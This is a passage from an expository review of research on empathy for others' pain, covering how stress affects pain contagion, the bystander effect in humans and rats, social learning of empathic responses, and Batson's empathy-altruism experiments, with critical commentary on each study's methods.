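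Playing the video game *Rock Band* together for 15 minutes also made strangers rate their pain higher in each other's company. According to McGill Reporter's *The secret of empathy*, playing it alone had no such effect, so the fun or distraction of the game cannot explain the result. But playing together not only reduces stress but also gives two people a shared experience and a chance to get to know each other, so the metyrapone experiment is the better test of whether stress is responsible.

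### Catching pain or showing it

The main limitation of these experiments is that the researchers measured contagion by the observer's own pain. Both students had a hand in the water, and neither had to say how the other felt. Jeffrey Mogil, the senior researcher, told McGill Reporter that friends "are indeed feeling each other's pain", but a student might also report more pain beside a friend because the friend's grimaces draw attention to how much the water hurts. The ratings also don't show whether the students were concerned for each other.

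Another possibility is that people hide pain from strangers and that metyrapone makes them less guarded. Students who took the drug did grimace and rub their hands more. A later mouse experiment, reported in *Prelimbic cortex glucocorticoid receptors regulate the stress-mediated inhibition of pain contagion* (Lidhar, Darvish-Ghane and colleagues, 2020), gives this idea some support. After the acid test, the researchers separated the mice from their partners and placed each one alone on a hot surface. Mice that had been with a stranger showed more signs of pain, such as licking and guarding their paws, and metyrapone reversed this. The researchers think the mice had been suppressing their pain while the stranger was there.

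Hiding pain cannot fully explain the students' ratings, though. If strangers had only hidden their pain, they should have reported less of it together than alone, but they reported about the same amount. They could have caught some of each other's pain and hidden a similar amount, but the ratings don't measure the two effects separately.

Stress hormones also play a more complicated role than the original account suggests. Lidhar and colleagues found that blood levels of corticosterone, the main glucocorticoid in mice, were no higher in pairs of strangers than in cagemates or in mice tested alone. The painful injection is itself stressful, which may have masked a difference. But glucocorticoid receptors in the prelimbic cortex, a region at the front of the brain, were more active in strangers. Blocking these receptors produced contagion between strangers, and infusing corticosterone into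 the same region prevented it between cagemates. These interventions are stronger evidence than the blood levels because they changed the behaviour in both directions. The blocker did not affect mice tested alone, so it did not simply increase pain.

In mice, contagion is missing only between male strangers that are both in pain. Lidhar and colleagues suspect that the risk of a fight prevents it, since female laboratory mice rarely fight. Two students at a tub of ice water are unlikely to fight, so if stress blocks contagion between them, the stress probably has another source, such as embarrassment. Mogil's remark that empathy seems to work "exactly the same way in mice and people" is therefore premature.

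### Stress that has nothing to do with the sufferer

In the experiments with strangers, the person in pain also caused the stress. Buruck, Wendsche and colleagues (2014), in *Acute psychosocial stress and emotion regulation skills modulate empathic reactions to pain*, instead stressed people before showing them pictures of unknown people's hands and feet. They used the Trier Social Stress Test, in which participants prepare a speech, deliver it to unfamiliar evaluators in front of a camera, and then do mental arithmetic. In an empty room, a control group read aloud about a holiday and did easier sums.

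The stressed group rated the pain in the painful pictures a little under half a standard deviation lower. The gap between their ratings of painful and harmless pictures was also smaller (p = 0.023, with 104 people in the analysis), so stress changed their response to pain, not just how they used the scale. But participants rated the intensity of the other person's pain, not their own feelings about it. Their heart rates did not predict their ratings, so it is unclear which part of the stress response lowered the ratings.

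Other researchers have found the opposite. The review *(State) empathy* describes an experiment in which people who had taken the same stress test rated others' pain as more unpleasant than a control group did. It also describes an imaging study in which stressed men's anterior insula, cingulate and somatosensory cortex responded more strongly to others' pain. In the University of Vienna's *Stress can increase empathy*, the imaging researchers interpret their results as evidence that stress makes people more empathic and more inclined to help.

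These findings would be consistent if stress made observers mind another person's pain more but judge it less carefully. The Vienna researchers similarly warn that stress may impair perspective-taking and lead to unwanted help. But Lamm and colleagues' needle ratings showed that intensity and unpleasantness are hard to separate. Stress also does not always impair the understanding of others. Nitschke, Pruessner and Bartz, in *Stress and Stress-Induced Glucocorticoids Facilitate Empathic Accuracy in Men*, found that stress made men better at judging other people's feelings and made no difference to women.

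The effect of stress on generosity is close to zero on average. Nitschke, Forbes and Lamm, in *Does stress make us more—or less—prosocial?* (2022), pooled 23 studies of economic games with 2,197 participants in total, and found a difference of only −0.06 standard deviations between stressed people and controls. These games involve sharing money rather than responding to pain, and an average near zero can hide opposite effects in different people. Azulay, Guy and colleagues, in *Empathy Modulates the Effect of Stress Reactivity on Generous Giving* (2022), found that stress responses were associated with more generosity in people who generally feel a lot of empathic concern, and with more selfishness in people who feel little.

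It is uncertain whether the same split applies to care for someone in distress. In *Navigating Stress*, Spencer, Bos and colleagues (2026) gave 130 young women either a stressful interview and maths test or a relaxed conversation and game, which they interrupted to have the women look after a simulated infant for ten minutes. The stressed women's care was not significantly less sensitive. Women who generally felt more empathic concern gave more sensitive care, but their level of concern did not change how stress affected their responses on separate empathy tests.

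### Danger that the observer shares

Stress may have a different effect when the observer and the sufferer face the same danger. *Neural defensive circuits underlie helping under threat in humans* (Vieira, Olsson and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 49 people lay in a scanner and watched what looked like live video of another participant. A coloured circle showed whether he was about to receive no shocks, one or two. If they refused to help, he always received the shocks. If they helped, there was a 70 percent chance that both would receive the shocks and a 30 percent chance that neither would.

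Under these terms, helping exposed the participant to more shocks than it spared the other man. When one shock was due, helping reduced his expected number of shocks from 1 to 0.7 but raised the participant's from 0 to 0.7. Refusals were still uncommon. Only 28 of the 49 participants refused at least once in every condition that involved shocks, so the prospect of pain did not stop people from helping.

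In the research team's earlier experiment with 98 participants, people helped more often when a shock was imminent than when it was some seconds away. The difference was not significant in the scanner experiment, although 27 people helped more when the shock was imminent and only 11 helped less. The researchers had asked participants to balance helping and refusing, which may have hidden an effect. The scanner experiment also had no condition in which the other man needed help and the participant was safe, so it cannot show how often people would have helped without danger to themselves.

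Vieira and colleagues' main conclusion, based on the brain data, is that the brain's defensive responses may promote helping. When participants had to decide early in a trial, regions involved in rapid escape, including the insula and part of the cingulate, were more active before participants helped than when they did not. People also helped more often if activity patterns in their left amygdala and left insula more closely matched how threatened they said they had felt. A match with the other man's distress did not predict helping.

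But the decision to help could also have caused the threat response. Participants who helped would probably receive a shock, while those who refused were safe, so people who intended to help had more reason to feel threatened. Their brains may have been responding to the shock they expected after deciding to help. An experiment could test this by giving observers the same chance of a shock whether or not they helped.

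People with more empathic concern helped less often in this experiment, contrary to earlier research. But Vieira and colleagues note that they would have needed at least 123 participants to reliably detect a relation of the size they had found before, so their result is weak evidence against a link between concern and helping.

Lojowska, Gross and De Dreu (2022), in *Anticipatory Threat Mitigates the Breakdown of Group Cooperation*, measured how much people contributed to a common fund with and without the threat of electric shocks. They found that the threat reduced the usual decline in cooperation. This result weakens the claim that fear generally turns people against each other, although the study measured contributions to a fund, not responses to someone's pain.

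The source of the danger may explain much of the disagreement. In Karos and colleagues' experiment, the person in pain had just hurt the observer. In Martin and colleagues' experiments, the stress probably came from the presence of the sufferer, who was a stranger. Observers had a reason to be wary of the sufferer in both cases. When a shock comes from a machine and threatens both people, the other person is more like an ally. This explanation does not account for Buruck and colleagues' result, because the people in their pictures had nothing to do with the stressful speech. The chance to help may also matter. *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations* argues that stress encourages helping when someone needs help at once, but an observer looking at a photograph of an injured hand cannot help.

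An experimenter could test both explanations by exposing observers to the same risk of shock from the sufferer, a third person or a machine, and varying whether they could help the sufferer immediately. If the source of the threat matters, observers should feel least concern for the sufferer when he controls the shocks, whether or not they can help him.

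## The presence and reactions of other people

Other people nearby can affect both how a witness feels about someone's pain and whether the witness helps. Suppose a cyclist falls off his bike outside a café and sits on the kerb holding his wrist. A woman drinking coffee may feel worse about the fall if the man at the next table gasps than if he shrugs and goes back to his newspaper. Whether she goes to help may also depend on how many other customers could do so. These effects need separate explanations, because she could feel terrible for the cyclist and still not help him.

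### Learning from another person's reaction

*The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies of whether people respond more or less to others' pain after seeing how someone else responds to it. The participants were young women in Beijing, and in the first study 52 women took part while in a brain scanner.

In a baseline session, each participant watched videos of another woman's hand receiving painful or painless electrical stimulation. She rated how she felt afterwards from 0 (nothing) to 100 (extremely bad). Next, in each of 48 learning trials, she watched a video, predicted how another person (the demonstrator) had rated it, and saw the demonstrator's rating. She then watched the same sufferer again and rated her own feelings. In a final session, she rated videos of a new sufferer without seeing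 anyone else's ratings.

The demonstrators were actors, and a computer generated their ratings. Their ratings of painful videos averaged 15 points above the participant's own baseline in the high-empathy group and 15 points below it in the low-empathy group. Their ratings of painless videos stayed close to the participant's average, so they seemed to differ from her only in how strongly they reacted to other people's pain.

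The participants' own ratings moved towards the demonstrators', rising in the high-empathy group and falling in the low-empathy group (p < 0.001 for the interaction between group and session). The change carried over to the new sufferer. A stranger's ratings were enough to produce it, although ratings of how bad someone feels do not measure empathic concern.

### How surprises shift the observer's ratings

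Zhou and colleagues explain the change by prediction errors. A prediction error is the demonstrator's actual rating minus the rating that the participant predicted. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard account of learning, each error changes the next prediction:

new prediction = old prediction + learning rate × prediction error.

The learning rate lies between 0 and 1 and determines how far one surprise moves the prediction. The same errors also shift the participant's own ratings:

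own rating = baseline rating + weight × discounted sum of prediction errors.

The discounted sum counts the latest error in full. The model multiplies the error before it by a discount factor between 0 and 1, the one before that by the square of the factor, and so on, so older errors count less. A factor of 1 would weight all errors equally, and a factor of 0 would leave only the latest.

Suppose a participant's baseline is 50, she expects the demonstrator to feel as she does, and the demonstrator always gives 65. Let the learning rate be 0.2, the discount factor 0.8 and the weight 0.2.

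| Trial | Prediction | Prediction error | Discounted sum | Own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 53.0 |
| 2 | 53.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 54.8 |
| 3 | 55.4 | 9.6 | 28.8 | 55.8 |
| 4 | 57.3 | 7.7 | 30.7 | 56.1 |

On the second trial, for example, her prediction is 50 + 0.2 × 15 = 53, which leaves an error of 12. The discounted sum is 12 + 0.8 × 15 = 24, so she rates her own feelings at 50 + 0.2 × 24 = 54.8.

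If the example continued, her rating would start to fall and would be back to about 51 by the twentieth trial, because the new errors shrink as her predictions approach 65 and the old ones fade. The real participants' ratings did not return to baseline. One likely reason is that the full model gives positive and negative errors separate weights. In the high-empathy group, only positive errors reliably affected participants' own ratings, and in the low-empathy group only negative errors did. The demonstrators' ratings varied from trial to trial, so a woman in the high-empathy group kept seeing some that were higher than she expected. These pushed her own ratings up, while lower-than-expected ones did little to bring them down. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people discount errors that do not fit what they have learned about the demonstrator.

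The model captures the direction of the change better than its details. It explained an average of 19 percent of the variation in each participant's ratings in the high-empathy group and 24 percent in the low-empathy group.

### Changed feelings or changed numbers

Seeing high numbers may lead people to give high numbers, whatever they feel. To test this, Zhou and colleagues ran a control study in which 56 women believed the ratings came from computers. These women learned to predict the ratings about as well as the women in the scanner had, but the prediction errors shifted their own ratings less (p = 0.021). So the effect depends partly on believing another person felt something. But the computers' ratings still had some influence, so some of the original effect may be due to the numbers alone.

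The other two studies addressed the pressure to please. In one, 52 women sat alone in a room without the experimenter, and in the other, 55 women did the task without having to predict the ratings. Both produced changes similar to those in the scanner study. Participants who scored high on questionnaires about conformity and social desirability did not change their ratings more than others did.

None of this rules out the simpler possibility that participants learned how to use the rating scale. A participant may not know what "65" means on a scale of bad feelings until she sees how someone else uses the scale. She could then raise her ratings without feeling any worse, and she would have more reason to learn the scale from a person than from a computer.

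The brain data are some evidence against this possibility. Between the baseline and the final session, the left anterior insula's response to painful videos increased in the high-empathy group (p = 0.039) and decreased in the low-empathy group (p = 0.018). Learning to use a scale should not change the insula's response, but paying more or less attention to the videos could. Zhou and colleagues also report that participants who gave the errors more weight had stronger coupling between the insula and the left temporoparietal junction in the high-empathy group (r = 0.71) and weaker coupling in the low-empathy group (r = −0.59). These correlations came from a search of the whole brain, so they are probably too high, for the reason Vul and colleagues gave.

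In the scanner study, participants also estimated the sufferer's pain and said how many minutes, up to 60, they would spend comforting her. In the high-empathy group, estimated pain rose from 6.4 to 7.1 on a nine-point scale, and the time offered rose from 20.8 to 26.1 minutes. In the low-empathy group, neither measure changed significantly (pain went from 6.7 to 6.8, and time from 24.7 to 26.5 minutes). Seeing an unmoved demonstrator made participants report feeling less bad, but it didn't make them offer less help. Zhou and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they conclude that unempathic people can undermine the motivation to help.

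The increase in the high-empathy group is also less impressive because that group started almost four minutes lower, and both groups ended up offering about the same amount of time. The researchers tested each group's change separately, which does not show that the changes differed. Within each group, participants whose ratings rose more (or fell less) tended to increase their offers more, with correlations of about 0.4, which is better evidence of a link. But the offers to comfort someone were hypothetical.

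The participants in all four samples were women, with an average age of about 21. Zhou and colleagues chose women so they could use female demonstrators throughout and avoid mixed-gender pairs. They found the same learning in a slightly older sample of white participants but did not test men.

Other people's opinions can also influence how professionals judge pain. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which other doctors' opinions affected how senior medical students assessed a person's pain, especially when the students were unsure whether it was genuine.

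### The bystander effect

The bystander effect is the tendency to help less when other people are present. Research on it began after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. The *New York Times* reported that 38 witnesses had done nothing to help her, and commentators blamed the apathy of city life. Historical work has since cast doubt on the story. Barleben and O'Mahony write in *Bystander Effect* that it is unclear whether any neighbours heard her cries and failed to alert the authorities.

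Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, proposed that the number of witnesses mattered more than their characters. They invited students to discuss personal problems over an intercom from separate rooms. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures. When his turn came again, he began to stammer and choke, said he was going to die, and fell silent. All the voices except the participant's were recordings, and the researchers varied how many other people she thought were listening. They measured how long she took to leave her room and find help.

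| Who else seemed to be listening | Participants | Reported before the voice stopped | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13 | 85% | 52 |
| One other person | 26 | 62% | 93 |
| Four other people | 13 | 31% | 166 |

Everyone who thought they were the only listener eventually reported the seizure, but only 62 percent of those who thought four others were listening did. The experimental groups were small, but later work supports the general finding. Barleben and O'Mahony describe a 1981 review by Bibb Latané and Steve Nida in which people helped more often when alone in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75 percent of people helped when alone, compared with less than 53 percent in groups.

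Many of the participants who did nothing had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they often asked the experimenter whether the man was all right. If anything, they seemed more upset than those who had gone for help. So the presence of others reduced helping, but there was no sign that it reduced participants' response to the man's distress.

Darley and Latané explain this by diffusion of responsibility. A sole witness knows that the victim depends on her, while a witness in a group shares the responsibility and any blame, and can tell herself that somebody else has already gone for help. The experiment isolates these influences well, because participants could not see or hear how the others were reacting.

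In most emergencies, people can see each other, which gives them two more reasons to hold back. They may be afraid of looking foolish if they overreact. They may also take other people's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong, when the others are just as unsure. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Observers in Zhou and colleagues' experiments also used someone else's reaction to decide how serious the event was.

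One result does not fit diffusion of responsibility. All five women who thought the other listener hoped to go to medical school and had experience in an emergency ward reported the seizure. If people leave the task to someone else, they should do so most readily when that person is well qualified. Five people are too few to refute the explanation, though.

The sex of other bystanders can also affect people's willingness to intervene. Barleben and O'Mahony describe experiments by Mark Levine and Simon Crowther in which participants watched footage of a man attacking a woman. Women said they were more likely to intervene when with other women and less likely when with men. Men were most willing when they were the only man among women. Diffusion of responsibility alone doesn't explain these results, since it would lead us to expect any additional person to make intervention less likely.

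### Personal distress as an explanation

Ruud Hortensius and Beatrice de Gelder think that bystanders may affect an observer before any reasoning about responsibility begins. In their 2014 paper, *The neural basis of the bystander effect*, people in a scanner saw an emergency while they did an unrelated colour-naming task. As the number of bystanders increased, activity decreased in brain regions that help prepare movement. Activity increased in regions for vision and attention, so participants were not simply ignoring the scene.

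Hortensius, Schutter and de Gelder (2016), in *Personal distress and the influence of bystanders on responding to an emergency*, link the effect of bystanders to differences between people. In their account, an observer first reacts to an emergency with personal distress, which prepares the body to fight, freeze or flee. Sympathy, or empathic concern, develops more slowly and encourages helping. They propose that bystanders increase distress without changing sympathy, and so should discourage helping most in people prone to distress. Bystanders plausibly increase distress when they are strangers, whose presence can itself be stressful.

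The researchers tested the account in four experiments, using one-second videos in which a woman either collapsed or stood up normally. In the first experiment, the woman was alone, and 30 participants pressed a button as fast as they could when a green dot appeared after each video. On average, they were no faster after a collapse. But those who scored higher on questionnaires about personal distress or sympathy responded relatively faster after a collapse.

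The second experiment, with 32 new participants, added one or four passers-by to some of the videos. People who scored high on perspective-taking slowed down as the number of bystanders increased (p = 0.01). The researchers had expected this slowing in people prone to personal distress, but the relation with distress was not significant (p = 0.11). Hortensius and colleagues suggest that people who habitually consider others' points of view needed more time to make sense of a crowded scene.

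In the third experiment, the researchers applied a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex of about 20 people and measured the response of a thumb muscle. A larger response means the motor system is readier to act. As the number of bystanders increased, this readiness fell more in people prone to personal distress (p = 0.03). In the fourth experiment, 50 people did the button task while remembering one or three two-digit numbers. When bystanders were present, personal distress predicted slower responses only when participants were remembering three numbers (p = 0.02). The researchers take this as evidence of an automatic reaction, because the memory task left little capacity for deliberate thought.

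These results support the account only weakly. In both experiments that compared zero, one and four bystanders, the effect of their number did not differ reliably between the collapse and the ordinary scene. The account therefore explains individual differences in an effect that did not clearly appear on average. Personal distress predicted those differences in two of the three experiments with bystanders, and in one of those only under a heavy memory load. In the fourth experiment, every video with bystanders came after the videos without them, so some people may have slowed down because they were tired or bored.

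These experiments are also limited because participants could not help anyone. Pressing a button after a green dot is very different from deciding whether to help a stranger. Darley and Latané's nervous participants fit the distress account better, but their nervousness may have resulted from their indecision, and the researchers did not measure whether they were generally prone to distress.

### Why a crowd can still be good for the victim

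If each person is less likely to help in a crowd, the victim may still be more likely to get help, because there are more people who might provide it. Darley and Latané give the formula for this. If each of n witnesses helps with probability P, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of them helps is:

1 − (1 − P)ⁿ.

(1 − P) is the chance that one witness does nothing, and (1 − P) to the power n is the chance that all of them do nothing. In the seizure experiment, participants who thought four others were listening believed there were five witnesses, including themselves. Applying the formula to the percentages who reported before the voice stopped gives the following result.

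| Witnesses | Chance that a given witness reports | Chance that at least one reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 1 − 0.38² = 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 1 − 0.69⁵ = 84% |

The extra witnesses almost exactly make up for each one's reluctance to help, so by the end of the seizure the victim would be about equally likely to have been helped in all three cases. But he would get help sooner from a single witness. After 45 seconds, about half of the sole witnesses had acted but nobody in the largest groups had, and that delay can matter to someone who is choking.

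With a smaller drop in individual helping, a victim would be more likely to get help from a crowd than from a lone bystander. Suppose each person would help 50 percent of the time when alone but only 20 percent of the time in a group of ten. The victim's chance of getting help would rise from 50 percent with one bystander to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent, with ten.

In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues analysed surveillance footage of 219 public arguments and fights in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, with an average of about 16 bystanders at each. They counted someone as intervening if that person made calming gestures or touches, blocked or pulled away an aggressor, or consoled or helped a victim. At least one person intervened in 90.9 percent of the conflicts, and an average of 3.76 people did so.

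These averages imply that about 23 percent of bystanders intervened. If 16 people each had an independent 23 percent chance of intervening, at least one would act about 98 percent of the time. The observed figure is lower, probably because some crowds were much smaller than average and because bystanders influence each other. A few conflicts may also have seemed too trivial for anyone to step in.

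Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that someone would intervene by 1.10. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 90.9 percent means odds of 10 to 1. One more bystander would raise those odds to 11 to 1, a probability of 91.7 percent. Each extra person therefore adds less to the probability of help when help is already likely.

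The rate of intervention was similar in all three cities, even though people regard Cape Town as much less safe. But most of the footage came from nightlife and business districts, so the result may not apply to suburbs or poorer areas. The researchers also defined intervention broadly, counting a raised palm whether or not it achieved anything. On the other hand, the footage had no sound, so they missed anyone who shouted at the fighters to stop.

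As Philpot and colleagues point out, the camera study does not refute the bystander effect. It did not compare people in crowds with people who were alone, so it cannot show whether each person was less likely to act in a crowd. Other evidence suggests that the effect depends on the kind of emergency. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a 2011 meta-analysis which found that the effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies, where people may even be more likely to intervene when others are present.

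Danger could have this effect because it makes an emergency obvious. Hortensius and colleagues cite an experiment in which the presence of bystanders reduced helping only when the situation was ambiguous, as pluralistic ignorance would predict. Having other bystanders nearby also makes it safer to step in. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a review of research using camera footage, reports that bystanders calm conflicts more successfully when there are more of them and they coordinate their actions. The same review cites a study in which the level of danger made no difference to whether bystanders intervened. This need not contradict the meta-analysis, because every incident on such footage is already a visible conflict.

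### Rats with indifferent companions

Diffusion of responsibility seems to require some reasoning about who else might act. Havlik, Vieira Sugano and colleagues (2020), in *The bystander effect in rats*, tested whether companions also affect helping in animals that presumably do not reason this way. A rat could free another from a small tube with a door that opened only from the outside. Most rats learn to do this over 12 daily sessions.

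Some of the rats had one or two companions given midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety. These companions could move around but took little interest in the trapped rat, and they opened the door in only 8 of 376 sessions. In this respect they resembled the actors in human experiments who are told not to help.

Most rats with drugged companions still made a first rescue, with 14 of the 16 opening the door at least once in the first six days, but they often failed to repeat it. Rats tested alone typically opened the door three days in a row, whereas those with drugged companions took several days longer to reach their third opening. With eight rats in each group, rats with two drugged companions made significantly fewer consecutive openings than rats tested alone (p = 0.04), but the difference was not significant for rats with one drugged companion (p = 0.12).

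Undrugged companions had the opposite effect. On the first day, rats opened the door in six of the eight groups of three free rats and in four of the eight pairs, but none of the eight rats tested alone did. Larger groups should produce more rescues by chance, as in the formula for human witnesses. To allow for this, Havlik and colleagues combined the records of 48 rats tested alone into every possible pair and trio, counting a rescue whenever any member had opened the door. The real groups did better on the first day than these artificial ones, so the rats must have encouraged each other.

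The rats also learned by watching. After six days in trios, they continued alone. Of the 17 that had not opened the door on the last day together, 13 opened it the next day, compared with 2 of 19 rats that had always been alone. Yet 4 of the 7 rats that had opened the door on the last day together did not open it when alone. Havlik and colleagues suggest that opening the door had become less rewarding without an audience.

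They explain the effect of drugged companions in a similar way. Freeing another rat is normally rewarding, so a rat does it again, but indifferent companions reduce the reward. The companions' familiarity also seemed to matter. A drugged companion of a different strain reduced helping among rats that had lived with a member of that strain, but rats that had never met the strain helped about as much as those tested alone. This is only suggestive, because the direct comparison between the two groups was not significant (p = 0.11 for consecutive openings).

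Havlik and colleagues conclude that if similar brain circuits produce the effect in both species, then either rats are cleverer than people think or human helping does not depend on reasoning and culture. They favour the second explanation. But the results do not show that the circuits are similar, and the effects differ. Drugged companions did not delay the rats' first rescue, and a difference appeared only when the rats had to repeat it. Darley and Latané's participants faced a single emergency and hesitated at once, so a gradual loss of reward cannot explain their behaviour. They also knew that others were listening but had no indifferent companion to watch.

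The experiments with rats show that indifferent companions can reduce helping without any thoughts about blame or responsibility. Something similar may happen to people who repeatedly deal with others' pain, such as a nurse whose colleagues never seem to care. But in a sudden emergency among strangers, people's beliefs about who else will act are still a better explanation for why they help less.

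### Watching someone being left out

In all these human experiments on helping, other people were passive or absent, but in bullying, some of them cause the harm. Torige, Yasumuro and Iwaki (2025), in *Bystanders witnessing social exclusion exhibit reduced physiological responses of empathy*, studied how people respond when they watch a group exclude someone. The suffering is social rather than physical, and the "bystanders" in the title are the people watching.

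Eighteen participants watched and then joined a computerised ball-throwing game with three computer-controlled players. At first, all the players threw to each other. Later, the experimenters told participants that relations in the group were not good, and two players stopped throwing to the third. Participants could not intervene while watching, but once they joined they could throw the ball to the excluded player.

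Torige and colleagues measured frontal theta power, the strength of brain waves at 4 to 8 cycles per second over the front of the head. It fell when a player was excluded (p = 0.011), although they had expected it to rise because earlier studies had found that it increases during empathy. The fall did not depend on whether participants could intervene. Participants still threw the ball to the excluded player more often than before, but the change in throwing did not correlate significantly with theta power (r = −0.26, p = 0.29).

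Torige and colleagues suggest that participants may have reduced their empathy to protect themselves from an unpleasant sight. They also mention that participants may have become less sensitive through repetition, or may not have responded with empathy at all. The researchers did not ask participants how they felt during the game, so the experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities. Theta power also reflects mental effort and conflict, so it could have fallen because the game had become familiar. This is a serious possibility because exclusion always came after the friendly game.

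The behavioural result also needs checking, because the paper reports t(17) = 1.74 with p < 0.001 for the increase in throws to the excluded player, but that t value corresponds to a p of about 0.10. Even if the increase is real, participants may have helped because the experimenters had just told them that two players would not pass to the third and had asked them to consider the players' relationships when choosing where to throw.

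## Whether changes in empathy change helping

People who feel less for someone in pain may help less as a result, but the two could also go together for other reasons. Suppose a man's neighbour burns her hand and asks him to drive her to hospital. He dislikes her, feels little for her and says he is busy. He may refuse because he feels little. Or his dislike may separately cause both the lack of feeling and the refusal, in which case making him feel more would not get her to hospital. Or he may first decide that he doesn't want to spend the evening in a waiting room, then avoid thinking about her hand so that he can refuse comfortably. To find out whether empathy affects helping, researchers have to change empathy and see whether people help more or less.

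### The empathy-altruism hypothesis

The psychologist Daniel Batson ran the best-known experiments of this kind. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) sets out his empathy-altruism hypothesis, which holds that feeling empathy for someone produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit that person. An ultimate goal is something a person wants for its own sake. By "empathy" Batson means empathic concern, not affective sharing.

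According to the main rival, the aversive-arousal reduction hypothesis, people help in order to end their own discomfort at seeing someone suffer. Both hypotheses predict that an observer will help if helping is the only way to stop seeing the suffering, but their predictions differ when the observer can simply leave.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes how Batson and colleagues tested this in 1981. Students watched what they thought was live video of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals. After two rounds, Elaine explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and an assistant suggested that the student watching might take her place. Some students would have to watch eight more rounds if they refused, while others could leave. To vary the students' concern for Elaine, the experimenters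 showed each of them a questionnaire she had supposedly filled in, which described values and interests either very similar to the student's own or very different.

| Concern for Elaine | Leaving | Helping, if people want to relieve their own discomfort | Helping, if concern is altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Easy | Low | Low |
| Low | Difficult | High | High |
| High | Easy | Low | High |
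| High | Difficult | High | High |

The predictions differ only for people who feel strong concern and can easily leave. In the experiment, students in this group were still willing to take Elaine's shocks, as the altruistic account predicts. According to In-Mind's *Altruism*, more than half a dozen experiments with this design have produced consistent results.

The result was different when the experimenters told students that the shocks would be at the highest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". Even students who reported a good deal of concern then tended to leave if they could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this compatible with Batson's hypothesis, because a person can sincerely want to help and want even more to avoid pain. That is a fair defence, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since neither helping nor leaving would count against it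 when helping is very painful. It also limits what the hypothesis implies, because concern can lead people to accept some discomfort for a stranger but may not be enough when helping would cause them real pain.

### Other explanations for the extra help

Leaving the room does not always end the discomfort. A man who walked out on his injured mother would keep thinking about her, so he might help her for his own peace of mind even if he were free to leave. Students who felt concern for Elaine could also have expected to keep thinking about her. In 2009, Stocks and colleagues tested this explanation by varying how easily people thought they could put the sufferer out of their minds. Empathy was associated with helping even when people expected to forget easily.

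People may also help because they fear what others will think. In an experiment by Fultz and colleagues (1986), students read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student who wanted a friend. The experimenters asked some students to imagine how Janet felt and others to read the notes objectively, then invited them all to spend time with her. For some students, sealed envelopes kept the decision private, and Janet would never learn they had been asked. Students who had imagined her feelings offered more time than those who had read objectively, whether or not anyone would know.

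Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) proposed a different explanation, that imagining another person's situation makes an observer feel at one with that person, and that this feeling, rather than concern, causes the observer to help. They measured oneness by asking people to choose between pairs of increasingly overlapping circles and to rate how well the word "we" described the relationship. The philosophical dispute is about whether helping someone with whom one feels at one is selfish. It would be selfish only if the helper literally believed that the two of them were the same person, and choosing overlapping circles does not show that the helper believes this.

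The causal part of the objection matters more here. Batson's group responded with two experiments designed to avoid methodological problems in the earlier work, and found that empathy did contribute to helping. But asking people to imagine someone's feelings can change their concern, oneness and attention together. Random assignment therefore shows that the instruction increases helping, while showing that concern is responsible requires more evidence. Varying how similar Elaine's questionnaire was to the participant's own isolates concern even less well, because people also tend to like those who share their values.

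Some people may help because they think they ought to, which is neither selfish nor altruistic in Batson's sense. None of his experiments was designed to rule this out. Whatever the ultimate motive, there is fairly good evidence that empathy increases helping. In 2018, McAuliffe and colleagues found support for this link in a preregistered online experiment with 680 participants, many more than in most of this research.

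The link may not be as strong for physical pain, since Janet was lonely rather than injured. *Subliminal perception of others' physical pain induces personal distress* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which social pain produced more empathic concern and physical pain more personal distress. In their own first experiment, Song and colleagues flashed pictures of painful scenes for 18 milliseconds, too briefly for any of the 25 students to report seeing them. The students' attention was then drawn more to fearful faces than to sad ones. Song and colleagues conclude that other people's pain first produces fear and avoidance rather than concern.

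This evidence is indirect, because attention to a sad face is a poor measure of concern and the researchers did not give anyone a chance to help. It also doesn't contradict Batson's hypothesis, which is about what people do when they feel concern, not whether seeing pain always produces it. But if seeing an injury mostly makes people want to get away, increasing their overall response to it could reduce helping.

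### Bodily responses and later helping

In *Skin Conductance Response to the Pain of Others Predicts Later Costly Helping*, Hein, Lamm and colleagues (2011) measured skin conductance first and helping afterwards. Twenty women received painful and painless shocks and saw another woman, an actor, apparently receive them too. In a second session, only the actor faced shocks. Before each one, the participant could take it herself, watch a video of pleasant landscapes while the actor received it, or watch the actor receive it. The women took 54 percent of the painful shocks on average and chose the landscapes 31 percent of the time.

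Women whose skin conductance had risen more in response to the actor's pain later took more shocks in her place (r = 0.51). With only 20 participants, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Fear of disapproval is unlikely to explain the result, because a computer supposedly assigned some of the shocks, so the actor could not tell which ones the participant had allowed.

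The women's arousal could reflect concern or personal distress. Distress is a less convincing explanation because a woman who only wanted to avoid an unpleasant sight could have watched the landscape video instead of taking a painful shock. But she would still have known what was happening to the actor, so the objection about peace of mind applies here too.

Hein and colleagues also found that women helped more if their response to the actor's pain was closer in size to their response to their own. They conclude that feeling as the other person feels is as important as feeling for her. But on average the women responded more than twice as strongly to their own shocks (0.53 versus 0.23), and for anyone who does so, the result has a simpler reading. Leaving out a constant, the published regression predicts helping from:

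0.58 × response to other − 0.40 × (response to self − response to other) = 0.98 × response to other − 0.40 × response to self.

In other words, among women who responded equally to the actor's pain, those who reacted less to their own shocks helped more. Perhaps they helped more because taking a shock bothered them less.

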